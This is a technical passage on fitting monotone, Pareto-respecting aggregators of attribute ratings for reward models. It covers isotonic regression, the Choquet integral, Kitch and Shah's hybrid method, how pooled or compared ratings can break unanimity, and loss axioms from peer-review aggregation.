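The arithmetic behind the middle-angle method still works when there are too many attributes to draw. Each pair of rated options gives one linear inequality in the weights, and a computer can look for weights that satisfy as many of these as possible. The result is a weighted sum with fixed trade-offs. When the trade-offs vary and the aggregator's shape is unknown, isotonic regression can fit a monotone aggregator to any number of attributes.

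## Fitting an aggregator that must respect the Pareto order

Isotonic regression assumes only that the aggregator is monotone. Other ways of fitting a monotone aggregator assume more about its shape, so they can learn from fewer ratings, but they stay wrong if the true shape is different. Four ratings are enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose answers score 1 or 2 for helpfulness and for correctness, and a rater gives these overall ratings:

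| Helpfulness | Correctness | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

Answer (2, 2) dominates (2, 1), yet the rater scored it a point lower. No monotone aggregator can reproduce all four ratings.

### Non-negative least squares

Linear regression chooses a weight aⱼ for each attribute and a constant b to minimise the squared error of the prediction Σ aⱼxⱼ + b. Non-negative least squares adds the requirement that every aⱼ be at least zero, which makes the prediction monotone. On the four ratings, it gives a weight of 1 to helpfulness and 0 to correctness, with a constant of 1.5. The prediction is 2.5 for the two answers whose helpfulness is 1, and 3.5 for the other two, so the total squared error is 1.

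Ordinary regression gives the same result here. If the rater had given (2, 2) a 2, ordinary regression would give correctness a weight of −0.5, and the constrained version would give it zero. When attributes are correlated, deleting the negative weight afterwards isn't enough, because the best values of the other weights change too.

A weighted sum needs the least data to fit. With five attributes, it has only six parameters, and if the true aggregator is also a weighted sum, doubling the number of ratings roughly halves the expected squared error.

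The weights are easy to read, but Kitch and Shah prove that they can put two attributes in the wrong order of importance. Suppose each attribute scores 0 or 1, and a rater gives 1 to answers that are both helpful and correct, 0.25 to those that are only helpful, and 0 to the rest. Helpfulness matters more to this rater, since it is worth something by itself and correctness is not. But if the data include no answers that are only correct, a weighted sum with weights of 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.75 for correctness fits every rating perfectly. A developer would wrongly conclude that correctness mattered three times as much as helpfulness.

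### A curve for each attribute

A more flexible model replaces each attribute's straight line with a curve that never falls, as UTASTAR does by requiring every rise to be non-negative. With five levels per attribute, each curve has four rises, so five attributes require 20 numbers and a constant. Curves can represent diminishing returns, as when a rater cares more about correctness rising from 0 to 1 than from 3 to 4. They don't improve the fit to the four ratings above, because a curve through only two levels is a line.

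Experts can also specify the curves in advance. *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) asks a decision-maker for one utility function per objective. Each function must never fall as its objective improves, and must have an upper limit so that no objective can outweigh all the others. The main example is the "soft-hard function". Below a hard bound, utility is minus infinity, which rules the option out. Above a soft bound, further improvement has diminishing returns, and past a saturation point it adds no utility.

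For correctness, such a function might give levels 0 to 4 the values −∞, 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Answers A (3, 4) and B (3, 3) would then tie, because correctness saturates at level 3. Any two answers with a correctness of 0 would also tie, even if one were much more helpful. The Pareto order permits both ties, but a developer may not want them.

Chen and colleagues assume that the decision-maker combines the objectives' utilities in some monotone way with unknown weights, which they don't try to fit. Their method first searches for many undominated options in the region that the utility curves favour, then picks a small set that should contain a good choice whatever the weights are. They tested it on radiotherapy plans for cervical cancer, engineering designs and a language model that had to be both concise and informative. Outside radiotherapy, a set of five options kept over 99 percent of the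 utility of the full set from the search. For radiotherapy, the final set offered over 3 percent more utility than the next best method's. However, they simulated the decision-maker's weights and measured utility with the same curves that guided the search, so the results show that the search works but not that the curves describe what people want.

The language-model test also suggests handling length through two attributes, conciseness and informativeness, where more of each is better. A medium length may be best because it balances the two, in which case a monotone aggregator of these attributes doesn't need an ideal length.

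### The Choquet integral

A sum of curves cannot represent interactions, where the value of one attribute depends on the level of another. The Choquet integral can represent some of them because it has a weight for every group of attributes, not just for each attribute alone. Herin (2025), in *Learning Preference Models*, defines these weights as a capacity, w. It is 0 for the empty group and 1 for all the attributes together, and it never falls when a group gains a member. To score an answer, put its attribute scores in order from lowest, z₍₁₎, to highest, z₍ₙ₎, and calculate

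C(z) = Σ (z₍ᵢ₎ − z₍ᵢ₋₁₎) × w(the attributes that score at least z₍ᵢ₎), with z₍₀₎ = 0.

With two attributes, this is the lower score plus a share of the gap between the scores. The share is the weight of whichever attribute scores higher. For answer A (3, 4), correctness is higher, so the score is 3 + w(correctness) × 1. For C (4, 2), it is 2 + w(helpfulness) × 2. Different capacities give these results:

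| w(helpfulness) | w(correctness) | A (3, 4) | B (3, 3) | C (4, 2) | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | Weighted sum |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | Weighted sum with a bonus for balance |
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Minimum |
| 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Maximum |

When the two weights add up to 1, the Choquet integral is an ordinary weighted sum. When they add up to less than 1, answers with balanced ratings gain an advantage. If both weights are one third, each contour line is two straight segments that meet on the diagonal. With helpfulness on the horizontal axis and correctness on the vertical axis, the slope is −2 where correctness is higher and −1/2 where helpfulness is higher.

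The weight on each attribute therefore depends on the answer, as it did with the gate that ranked E above D, but that reversal can't happen here because raising a score never lowers the total. As long as the order of the scores stays the same, raising one of them changes the total at a rate equal to the weight of a group minus the weight of a smaller group inside it, which is never negative. When two scores are equal, the formulas for the two orders give the same total, so the total doesn't drop when one score overtakes another.

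Herin illustrates interactions with a mayor choosing a plan for a train station. Each plan has scores out of 10 for metro connections, closeness to the city centre and economic viability. If the metro connections score 10, the mayor prefers a viable plan far from the centre, (10, 0, 10), to a less viable one close to it, (10, 10, 5). If they score 3, people need a station they can reach without the metro, so the mayor prefers (3, 10, 5) to (3, 0, 10). No sum of curves can reproduce both choices, because metro connections contribute equally to both plans in each pair and cancel out. A Choquet integral can reproduce them by giving connections and closeness together no more weight than connections alone.

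A capacity on n attributes has 2ⁿ − 2 free values, which is 30 for five attributes and 524,286 for nineteen. A common way to reduce this number is to allow interactions only between pairs of attributes, which leaves 14 and 189 free values. For given attribute scores, the aggregate score is linear in the capacity, so fitting the capacity is still a least-squares problem with linear constraints.

The method also compares attributes with each other, so they must share a scale, with a 3 for helpfulness being as good as a 3 for correctness. If the analyst learns a curve for each attribute together with the capacity, the unknowns multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex, so an algorithm can get stuck on a poor solution. Herin notes that a standard approach is to determine the curves first, using specially designed questions, and then the capacity.

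### Monotone networks, trees and lattices

A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and no unit's output falls as its input rises, because raising a rating then can't lower the output of any layer. But with the common rectifier unit, max(0, x), non-negative weights can produce only convex functions. Such a network can't score the midpoint between two answers higher than the average of their scores, so it can't represent the minimum of the ratings, which is 0 for (4, 0) and (0, 4) but 2 for their midpoint, (2, 2). Designers can solve this by adding concave units or by taking maxima and minima of several weighted sums.

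A network can handle many attributes because it doesn't need a separate number for every group of them. But training may not find the best fit, and someone has to choose the network's size and training settings.

Gradient-boosted trees start with the same prediction for every answer, then repeatedly fit a small decision tree to the errors and add a fraction of its output to the prediction. In the monotone version, no tree's output may fall when an attribute score rises. The final prediction is also monotone because it adds up monotone trees with non-negative weights. It changes in steps, so approximating a smooth slope takes many trees.

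A lattice stores scores at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. Interpolation matters for reward models because predicted attribute scores are usually fractions. If a lattice stores 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.5 for the four answers in the example, it gives an answer predicted at (1.5, 1.5) their average, 3. A lattice is monotone if moving up one level on any attribute never lowers the stored score.

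The smallest lattice stores scores only for the corners, where every attribute is at its lowest or highest level. With attributes scaled from 0 to 1, this is the multilinear utility, which Herin describes as another way to extend a capacity. If each of two attributes alone has a weight of one third, the multilinear utility gives the point (0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.42, while the Choquet integral gives 0.5. A lattice has the same problem with long lists of attributes as the Choquet integral, since even the smallest lattice has 2ⁿ corners for n attributes.

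### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression gives every observed combination of attribute scores its own fitted value, f, and minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², subject to f(xᵢ) ≥ f(xⱼ) whenever xᵢ is at least as good as xⱼ on every attribute.

In the example, the ratings of (1, 1) and (1, 2) don't conflict with any others, so their fitted values remain 2 and 3. The ratings of (2, 1) and (2, 2) are in the wrong order. The constraint requires f(2, 2) to be at least f(2, 1), and any gap between the two values would only add error, so both take the same value, c. The error on these two answers is then

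(4 − c)² + (3 − c)²,

which is smallest at their average, c = 3.5. The total squared error is 0.5, half that of the weighted sum.

In general, each fitted value is the average rating of all the options that share it, a standard result that Kotłowski and Słowiński cite in *On Nonparametric Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*. The number of ratings each option receives therefore affects the fitted values. If three raters had each given (2, 1) a 4 and only one had given (2, 2) a 3, both would get (4 + 4 + 4 + 3)/4 = 3.75.

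A conflict can also affect the fitted values of other answers. Suppose the rating of (1, 2) had been 3.8 instead of 3. This is higher than the shared value of 3.5, but (2, 2) dominates (1, 2) as well, so all three answers would share the average of 3.8, 4 and 3, which is 3.6. One low rating for the best answer would have lowered the fitted values of the two others. This is useful if the low rating was careless, but harmful if the rater had a good reason for it.

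The fitting problem has a single best solution, but finding it can be slow. Kotłowski and Słowiński cite an exact algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of options, so twice as many options can take sixteen times as long. A faster method gives approximate answers in time that grows with the square of that number. Options whose ratings conflict with no others can be left out, since their fitted values are already known. For a related problem with 5,000 options and six attributes, leaving out such options and splitting the problem by rating level cut the time from 291 seconds to 2.5 seconds.

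The larger cost is data. The table shows how many numbers each method needs if every attribute has five levels.

| Aggregator | Five attributes | Nineteen attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 6 | 20 |
| Sum of curves | 21 | 77 |
| Choquet integral with pairs only | 14 | 189 |
| Full Choquet integral | 30 | 524,286 |
| Isotonic regression, if all combinations occur | 3,125 | About 19 trillion |

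The Pareto constraint makes up for some of this, because a rating for one combination also limits the values of those above and below it. But it helps only when one option is at least as good as another on every attribute, which becomes less common as attributes are added. In an extreme case from Kotłowski and Słowiński, two attributes trade off exactly, so every option lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and a rater approves of an option whenever x₁ is at least 0.5. No option dominates any other, so isotonic regression can match all the training ratings, but these don't limit its predictions for new options. It therefore gives every new option the same prediction and is wrong half the time, however many ratings it has. A weighted sum would learn this preference from a few ratings.

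On a five-level scale the same combinations recur, so more ratings help. But if the ratings don't cover a trade-off, the analyst has to assume something about its shape.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

Simple models, by contrast, can stay wrong even with unlimited data. Kitch and Shah prove this for weighted sums, for sums of curves followed by any monotone transformation, and for models that also include products of transformed attributes. For two or more attributes with at least four levels each, some monotone aggregator differs from every model of these kinds by at least a fixed average squared error. The proof assumes that all combinations of scores are equally common.

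For sums of curves, three levels are enough to see why. Suppose a rater gives these overall ratings:

| | Correctness 1 | Correctness 2 | Correctness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Helpfulness 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Helpfulness 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ratings rise along every row and column, so they are monotone. Suppose a sum of curves ranked the answers in the same order. The answers rated 2, 3, 4 and 5 are (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2), with helpfulness written first. Only helpfulness changes between the first and last of these, from 1 to 2, and between the middle two, from 2 to 3. The middle two rank between the first and last, so the step from 1 to 2 must add more to the sum than the step from 2 to 3.

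The answers rated 5, 6, 7 and 8 are (2, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 2). Here the outer gap is the step from 2 to 3 and the inner gap is the step from 1 to 2, so the step from 2 to 3 must be worth more. The two requirements can't both hold. A monotone transformation of the total doesn't help, because it leaves the order unchanged.

The guaranteed error is small, however. Kitch and Shah call it as bad as random guessing "up to a constant factor", but the constant in their proof is 1/18,432 in squared error on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a typical error of about 0.007, or 0.03 points on HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4. They also prove that a sum of curves can misorder a fixed share of all pairs, but their construction guarantees only about one in 81. The actual errors may be much larger, and measuring them requires data.

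### Between isotonic and linear

Kitch and Shah combine the two extremes. Their method fits a monotone function, f, and a weighted sum with non-negative weights, g, at the same time. With N ratings and M distinct combinations of attribute scores, it minimises

(1/N) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/M) × Σ (f(x) − g(x))².

The first sum runs over the ratings and measures how well f fits them. The second runs over the distinct combinations and measures how far f is from a weighted sum. If λ is 0, the result is isotonic regression. As λ grows, f moves towards g, and an infinite λ gives non-negative least squares. For the four ratings, the fitted values are:

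| Answer | Rating | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

As λ rises, the one-point gap between (1, 1) and (1, 2) shrinks, because in a weighted sum correctness adds the same amount at both levels of helpfulness. The values for (2, 1) and (2, 2) stay at 3.5 because every version of the model is monotone.

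The method chooses λ by cross-validation. It fits the model to three quarters of the ratings with each of 20 values of λ, including zero and infinity, and keeps the value that gives the best predictions on the remaining quarter. It then refits the model to all the data with that value.

Some combinations of attribute scores may not occur in the ratings. Monotonicity gives each of them a lower and an upper limit, as it did for the test points in Vojtáš's exercises. If no observed combination lies below it, the lower limit is the lowest fitted value overall, and if none lies above it, the upper limit is the highest. The method then uses the midpoint of the two limits, unless λ is infinite, when it uses the weighted sum.

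Suppose the scale in the example also had a level 3, and λ were 0. An answer at (1, 3) must score at least 3, because it dominates (1, 2). No rated answer dominates it, so its upper limit is 3.5 and it gets 3.25. An answer at (3, 3) gets 3.5, the same as (2, 2), although it is better on both attributes. The fit respects the Pareto order, but a language model trained on this reward would have no incentive to improve beyond the answers people had rated.

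The chosen λ depends on the shape of the preferences and the amount of data. When Kitch and Shah simulated ratings from a weighted sum, their method chose an infinite λ about half the time. When they used a minimum instead, it chose infinity only 2 percent of the time and zero 46 percent of the time. On real data, it chose infinity for a set of just 89 evaluations of robotics designs, 8 for the full set of 3,850 evaluations, and 0 for a subset of 3,042 of those. In datasets of this size, a single random split can change the choice substantially, so the chosen λ is not a reliable test of whether raters use a weighted sum.

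### What the guarantees promise

Kitch and Shah prove two guarantees, both for the model before it is refitted to all the data. The first is that if the true aggregator is a weighted sum, the model's worst-case expected error is at most a constant times that of non-negative least squares, and the constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of λ values. So an analyst who is unsure whether preferences are linear risks little by using the flexible method.

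For any monotone aggregator on d attributes, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

N^(−1/d) × (log N)^γ,

where γ depends only on d. Each combination of scores must have some chance of occurring. The error therefore falls to zero as the number of ratings grows, which is not true of a weighted sum or a sum of curves.

But the guaranteed rate is slow. If we ignore the logarithmic factor, halving the bound takes four times as many ratings with two attributes, 32 times as many with five, and over 500,000 times as many with nineteen. The logarithmic factor weakens the bound further. With five attributes, γ is 15.5, so at a million ratings (log N)^γ is greater than 10¹⁷, while N^(−1/5) is only about 0.06. The error can't exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative for realistic datasets unless the constant is extremely small. The method may do much better than the bound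 in practice, so the experiments are needed to judge how well it works.

### Simulated ratings and hotel reviews

Kitch and Shah simulated two attributes with five levels each and between 50 and 1,000 noisy ratings, repeating each setting 50 times. Their method matched linear regression on the weighted sum even with 50 ratings. On the minimum, the linear model's average error was about 1.2 times that of their method with 50 ratings and over 13 times with 1,000. The linear model stopped improving on the minimum and the product at around 400 ratings, while their more flexible method kept improving.

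These were good conditions for a flexible method. Two attributes with five levels each have only 25 combinations, so 1,000 ratings provide about 40 per combination. A reward model with five such attributes would need 125,000 ratings to match that.

The hotel data come closer to that situation. Tripadvisor guests gave one to five stars for value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality, as well as an overall rating. The six attribute ratings can combine in 15,625 ways, and each of the four datasets contained 197,000 to 371,000 reviews. Kitch and Shah fitted the models to 80 percent of the reviews and tested them on the rest.

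They report prediction error and "reducible" error. Prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual overall ratings. Much of it is noise, since guests who give identical attribute scores often give different overall ratings. To separate out the noise, they fitted isotonic regression to the test reviews themselves, which gives the lowest error any monotone function could achieve on them. Reducible error is the prediction error minus this minimum.

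| Reviews | Prediction error, linear | Prediction error, Kitch and Shah | Reduction | Reducible error, linear | Reducible error, Kitch and Shah | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guests, 2019 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 11.6% | 0.041 | 0.013 | 69.1% |
| Business | 0.209 | 0.192 | 8.0% | 0.031 | 0.014 | 54.6% |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 8.0% | 0.026 | 0.012 | 54.2% |
| Families | 0.219 | 0.200 | 8.3% | 0.030 | 0.011 | 61.3% |

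The isotonic fit to the test reviews also captures some of their noise, which inflates reducible error by the same amount for both methods. The percentage reductions in reducible error are therefore probably too low. Even so, most of the prediction error is noise that neither method can remove. Kitch and Shah suggest that linear regression may be good enough for predicting noisy ratings, and that their method is more useful for finding out what people value.

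For example, they held the other attributes at three stars and varied one at a time. Raising service from one star to two made a large difference to the predicted overall rating, but raising it from four to five made almost none. Location and value followed a similar pattern. So one very bad feature can spoil a stay, while one excellent feature does little for an otherwise average hotel. A weighted sum can't represent this because it counts every extra star on an attribute equally.

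A monotone neural network and monotone boosted trees are stronger baselines than a linear model. In the simulations, Kitch and Shah found that their method beat the trees on all three kinds of preference. It performed about as well as the network on the weighted sum and the product, and much better on the minimum. On the hotel data, their method's reducible error ranged from 0.011 to 0.014, compared with 0.013 to 0.015 for the network and 0.016 to 0.023 for the trees. Their method had the lowest error on all four datasets, but its lead over the network was only 0.001 or 0.002, which is no larger than the standard errors.

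All the models in these comparisons are monotone, including the linear one, because its weights can't be negative. The results therefore favour flexibility among monotone models but don't test the Pareto constraint. Reducible error can't test it either, because it measures distance from the best monotone fit. If some guests gave lower overall ratings to hotels that they scored higher on every attribute, this measure would count their preferences as noise. Testing the constraint requires an equally flexible model that can violate the Pareto order.

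## Pooling raters whose trade-offs conflict

A flexible aggregator can break the Pareto order, but it will do so only if something in the ratings leads it to. Disagreement about trade-offs is not enough if each rater respects the Pareto order, because the average of their ratings then respects it too. The average can still break the order if some raters are given better items to rate than others.

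### Four kinds of inconsistency

Two overall ratings can conflict because of random error, as when a rater misreads an answer or hesitates between a 3 and a 4. Such errors average out over many ratings. Raters can also differ consistently. If one is always more willing than another to give up correctness for helpfulness, more ratings only make the difference clearer. A single rater's trade-offs can also drift, for example if she becomes stricter about errors over several weeks. Having her rate the same answer twice in one session mostly measures random error, while having her rate it again a month later also measures drift.

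Finally, a choice can depend on the other options shown. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 percent of people choose Paris and 30 percent choose London. Adding a decoy, a London trip without the coffee, might raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40 percent, even though hardly anyone wants the decoy. Researchers have observed this effect within individuals as well as in averages.

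De Peuter and colleagues build on a theory in which people have stable preferences but judge them imprecisely. A person has only a rough sense of what each trip is worth, but can usually tell which trip is better on a given attribute. When they notice that one London trip beats the other on coffee and is no worse on any other attribute, its estimated value rises.

De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate this theory and fitted them to four sets of human choices. The resulting model predicted held-out choices better than Bradley-Terry on all four, though it reduced the prediction loss by only 1 to 6 percent. An older model that learns context effects from the data did even better on two of them. The inferred preferences changed much more. In one dataset, people chose the more compact of two voting districts, and small groups separately ranked larger sets of districts. Kendall's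 tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) between the groups' rankings and those implied by the model was 0.162 for Bradley-Terry and 0.622 for the new model. People saw only two districts at a time, so decoys can't explain the gain. It must have come from how the model treats attribute comparisons, helped by prior assumptions that the researchers found essential for this test.

The decoy shifts choices between Paris and London, which are incomparable, so a Pareto constraint doesn't correct the shift. But if only some options appear next to decoys, a reward model can score a worse option above a better one. Suppose people choose one London trip over Paris 30 percent of the time with no decoy present. They choose a second London trip, with a slightly worse hotel, over Paris 40 percent of the time when a decoy is present, and nobody picks the decoy. A Bradley-Terry model that ignores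 the decoy scores the better trip 0.85 below Paris and the worse one only 0.41 below. Raters may see a decoy when they rank four answers at once, but not when they compare two at a time.

### Why averaging preserves the Pareto order

Suppose rater i gives an item with attribute scores x an overall rating of fᵢ(x), plus random error that averages zero. Let pᵢ be the probability that rater i is the one who rates the item. If this probability is the same for every item, the expected rating is

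F(x) = Σ pᵢ fᵢ(x).

Now let x dominate y. The difference between their expected ratings is

F(x) − F(y) = Σ pᵢ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)).

Every rater is monotone, so no bracket is negative. The probabilities are also nonnegative, so F(x) is at least F(y) and the pooled aggregator is monotone.

The proof makes no assumption about raters' trade-offs. One rater may look only at helpfulness, another only at correctness, and a third at whichever is lower. A rater's trade-offs can also change over time, because the same person on two different days can count as two raters, as long as the day doesn't affect which items they see. With few ratings per item, chance can still put two averages in the wrong order, but this becomes rarer as ratings accumulate.

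A reversal that persists in a large dataset therefore needs another explanation. Raters may prefer less of some attribute, such as length. Otherwise, the mix of raters or some unrecorded factor may vary with the attribute scores.

### Lenient raters, strict raters and missing attributes

Suppose two raters each average an item's helpfulness and correctness, then the lenient one adds 1 and the strict one subtracts 1. The strict rater rates 90 percent of the items with attribute scores of (3, 3), and the lenient rater rates 90 percent of those with (2, 2).

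| Item | Lenient rating | Strict rating | Share rated by the strict rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4 | 2 | 90% | 2.2 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 1 | 10% | 2.8 |

Both raters scored the (3, 3) items one point higher, yet the items' average score is 0.6 points lower. This could easily happen at a company that sends its hardest prompts to its most experienced raters.

If there are equally many items of each kind, isotonic regression gives them all 2.5. This removes the reversal, but it also erases a difference on which both raters agree. Subtracting each rater's average first works better, but it puts the (3, 3) items ahead by only 0.36 points. The strict rater saw better items, which raised that rater's average, so subtracting it also removes some of the real difference between the items. Estimating each rater's leniency together with the aggregator recovers the full one-point difference,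 since both raters scored some items of each kind.

Assigning items at random prevents this problem when the attribute scores come from elsewhere, but it may not when raters supply those scores themselves. Suppose three quarters of the items deserve (3, 3) and the rest deserve (2, 2), and each item is randomly assigned to Mira or Tom with equal probability. Mira reports the attribute scores accurately and gives an overall rating one point below them. Tom reports both attributes one point too low and gives an overall rating one point above his reported scores. A reported (3, 3) can come only from Mira, with an overall rating of 2. A reported (2, 2) comes from Tom three quarters of the time, with an overall rating of 3, and otherwise from Mira, with a 1, so its average is 2.5. The pooled ratings therefore rank (2, 2) above (3, 3), even though both raters are monotone and the assignment was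 random.

An omitted attribute can cause the same reversal. Suppose raters take two points off any answer that rambles, and nobody records rambling. If 80 percent of (3, 3) answers ramble but only 10 percent of (2, 2) answers do, the average ratings are 1.4 and 1.8. An unconstrained aggregator that learns this reversal will predict new ratings correctly as long as rambling remains this much more common among the (3, 3) answers. But if used as a reward, it would teach a language model to be less helpful and less correct, when the raters only wanted it to stop rambling. A Pareto constraint would prevent that but make the predictions worse, while recording the missing attribute would avoid both problems.

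### Majorities that form a cycle

Some conflicts have no solution of this kind. Suppose options X, Y and Z score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three attributes, and three raters each care about a different attribute.

| Rater cares about | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Attribute 1 | Z, Y, X |
| Attribute 2 | Y, X, Z |
| Attribute 3 | X, Z, Y |

Two of the three raters prefer Y to X, two prefer X to Z, and two prefer Z to Y. No aggregator can reproduce all three majorities, because no set of scores can put Y above X, X above Z and Z above Y. A single rater who always picks the option that is ahead on more attributes would produce the same cycle.

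A Pareto constraint doesn't order any of the three pairs, since all are incomparable. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the cycle gives the three options equal scores, and averaging the raters' scores also ties them, at 2 each. A tie is a fair summary here, but raters who agreed that the three options were equally good would produce the same result.

### Choosing a loss for pooled ratings

With real ratings, an analyst also has to decide how to measure the distance between the pooled function and each rater's opinions. Writing the function by hand avoids this choice. Noothigattu and colleagues recall that the organisers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, tried this with eight criteria scored from 1 to 6. They told reviewers to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 on some criterion and no 1 on any. Under that rule, reviewers had to strongly accept a clearly written paper that was below average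 in every other respect, and many ignored the instructions.

Noothigattu and colleagues instead fit a monotone function f that minimises the L(p,q) loss,

[Σᵢ (Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|^p)^(q/p)]^(1/q),

where yᵢₐ is reviewer i's recommendation for paper a and xᵢₐ is the set of criteria scores. The exponent p determines how one reviewer's errors on different papers combine, and q determines how the totals for different reviewers combine. Setting both to 2 gives isotonic regression, and setting both to 1 minimises the sum of absolute errors.

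Peer review has no correct answers against which to test these choices, so they judge the loss by three axioms. Consensus requires the function to match any recommendation on which all reviewers agree. Efficiency is a condition on sorted recommendations, related to unanimity. Strategyproofness means that no reviewer can pull the result closer to their own opinion by misreporting it. They prove that only p = q = 1 satisfies all three.

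The proof assumes that everyone reviews every paper and that all reviewers agree on the criteria scores. The loss then splits into a separate sum for each paper, and the paper's median recommendation minimises that sum. Since every reviewer is monotone, a paper that dominates another gets at least as high a recommendation from each of them, so its median is at least as high. The medians therefore satisfy the Pareto constraint without it being enforced, as the averages did.

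The median also resists manipulation. If two reviewers give a paper a 4 and a third believes it deserves a 6, the average is 4.67. The third reviewer can raise the average to 6 by reporting a 10, but the median remains 4. On 9,197 reviews from the IJCAI 2017 conference, the papers this method would have selected had a 79.2 percent overlap with those accepted.

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that the median ignores too much. It gives a paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 the same score as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8, and it ties 3, 1 and 4 with 2, 3 and 9. They propose a further axiom, consistency, which requires a paper to score strictly higher than another if its sorted recommendations are at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. The loss satisfies this axiom whenever p and q are equal and greater than 1, as in least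 squares.

But they also prove that no continuous method can satisfy consensus, consistency and strategyproofness together. Averaging, for example, is not strategyproof. Suppose one reviewer thinks a paper deserves a 5 and another gives it a 6. If both report honestly, the average is 5.5. If the first reviewer reports a 4 instead, the average falls to 5, which is the score that reviewer wanted. The choice of loss therefore depends on the raters. Authors and reviewers compete for places at a conference, so manipulation is a concern there. Hired raters have less reason to manipulate a reward model, which weakens the case for the median.

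A more serious problem arises when reviewers disagree about the criteria scores, as they nearly always do. Barceló and colleagues prove that the method is then no longer continuous, so a tiny misreport can change the result greatly. Suppose one review has criteria scores of (3.00, 3.00) and a recommendation of 2, while another has (2.99, 3.01) and a recommendation of 8. Neither dominates the other, so the fitted function can match both recommendations. If the 3.01 becomes 2.99, the first review dominates the second, and its fitted value must be at least as high. Any shared value from 2 to 8 then gives the same minimum total absolute error, and the tie-breaking rule chooses the smallest. The second review's fitted value therefore drops from 8 to 2. Least squares would set both values to 5.

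Unlike human ratings on a five-level scale, a reward model's predicted attribute scores can shift by such small amounts, so small prediction errors can change which pairs the Pareto constraint applies to. The organisers of AAAI 2022 nevertheless used the method to flag reviews whose recommendations fitted poorly with their own criteria scores.

### How comparisons can make every weight negative

The averaging proof applies to ratings. Pooling is more likely to fail with comparisons, because they record only which answer won, not by how much. Suppose three raters compare three answers whose helpfulness and correctness scores are (0, 4), (1, 3) and (4, 1). Two raters care only about helpfulness and one cares only about correctness. If each rater instead rates the answers by the score they care about, the average ratings are 1.33, 1.67 and 3, and linear regression recovers weights of two thirds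 for helpfulness and one third for correctness.

If they make comparisons instead, two out of three raters prefer (4, 1) to (1, 3), and two out of three prefer (1, 3) to (0, 4). The majority is the same size for both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the rewards are evenly spaced, at 0, 0.47 and 0.94. A weighted sum with weights h and c can match that spacing only if the two steps are equal:

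h − c = 3h − 2c, which gives c = 2h.

Each step is then worth h − 2h = −h, which must be positive, so h has to be negative. The best fit gives helpfulness a weight of −0.47 and correctness a weight of −0.94, even though no rater dislikes either. All three raters would prefer an answer rated (2, 4) to one rated (1, 3), but the model scores it 1.4 points lower.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of failure is general. It covers rewards that are linear in an answer's features and fitted by minimising any of a wide class of convex losses that includes Bradley-Terry. Every such method violates unanimity on some set of rankings, even when every rater ranks every answer. The proof adds near-copies of the answers and places one copy so that all raters prefer it to the original. Comparisons between near-copies barely affect the loss,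 so the weights hardly change and the model misranks the unanimous pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that one parameter value in the published proof is wrong, but that the result holds once it is corrected.

The restriction to linear rewards matters. If each answer can have any reward at all, and raters compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their overall win rate. An answer that everyone prefers to another wins at least as often against every third answer, so unanimity holds. But a table of separate rewards can't score new answers, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail for more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights.

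Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. An answer that is better on every principle then has unanimous support, so respecting unanimity is the same as respecting the Pareto order. They consider unanimity among principles more realistic than unanimity among people, since a large group of raters will rarely all agree.

Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only majority preferences can violate unanimity, and they propose a rule that avoids this failure. It uses the Copeland score, which counts how many other answers an answer beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the answer with the highest Copeland score that some linear reward could place there without reversing any unanimous pair. This satisfies unanimity and also reproduces the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can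 express it. However, they assume that a linear reward can reproduce each rater's ranking, which may not be true of real rankings.

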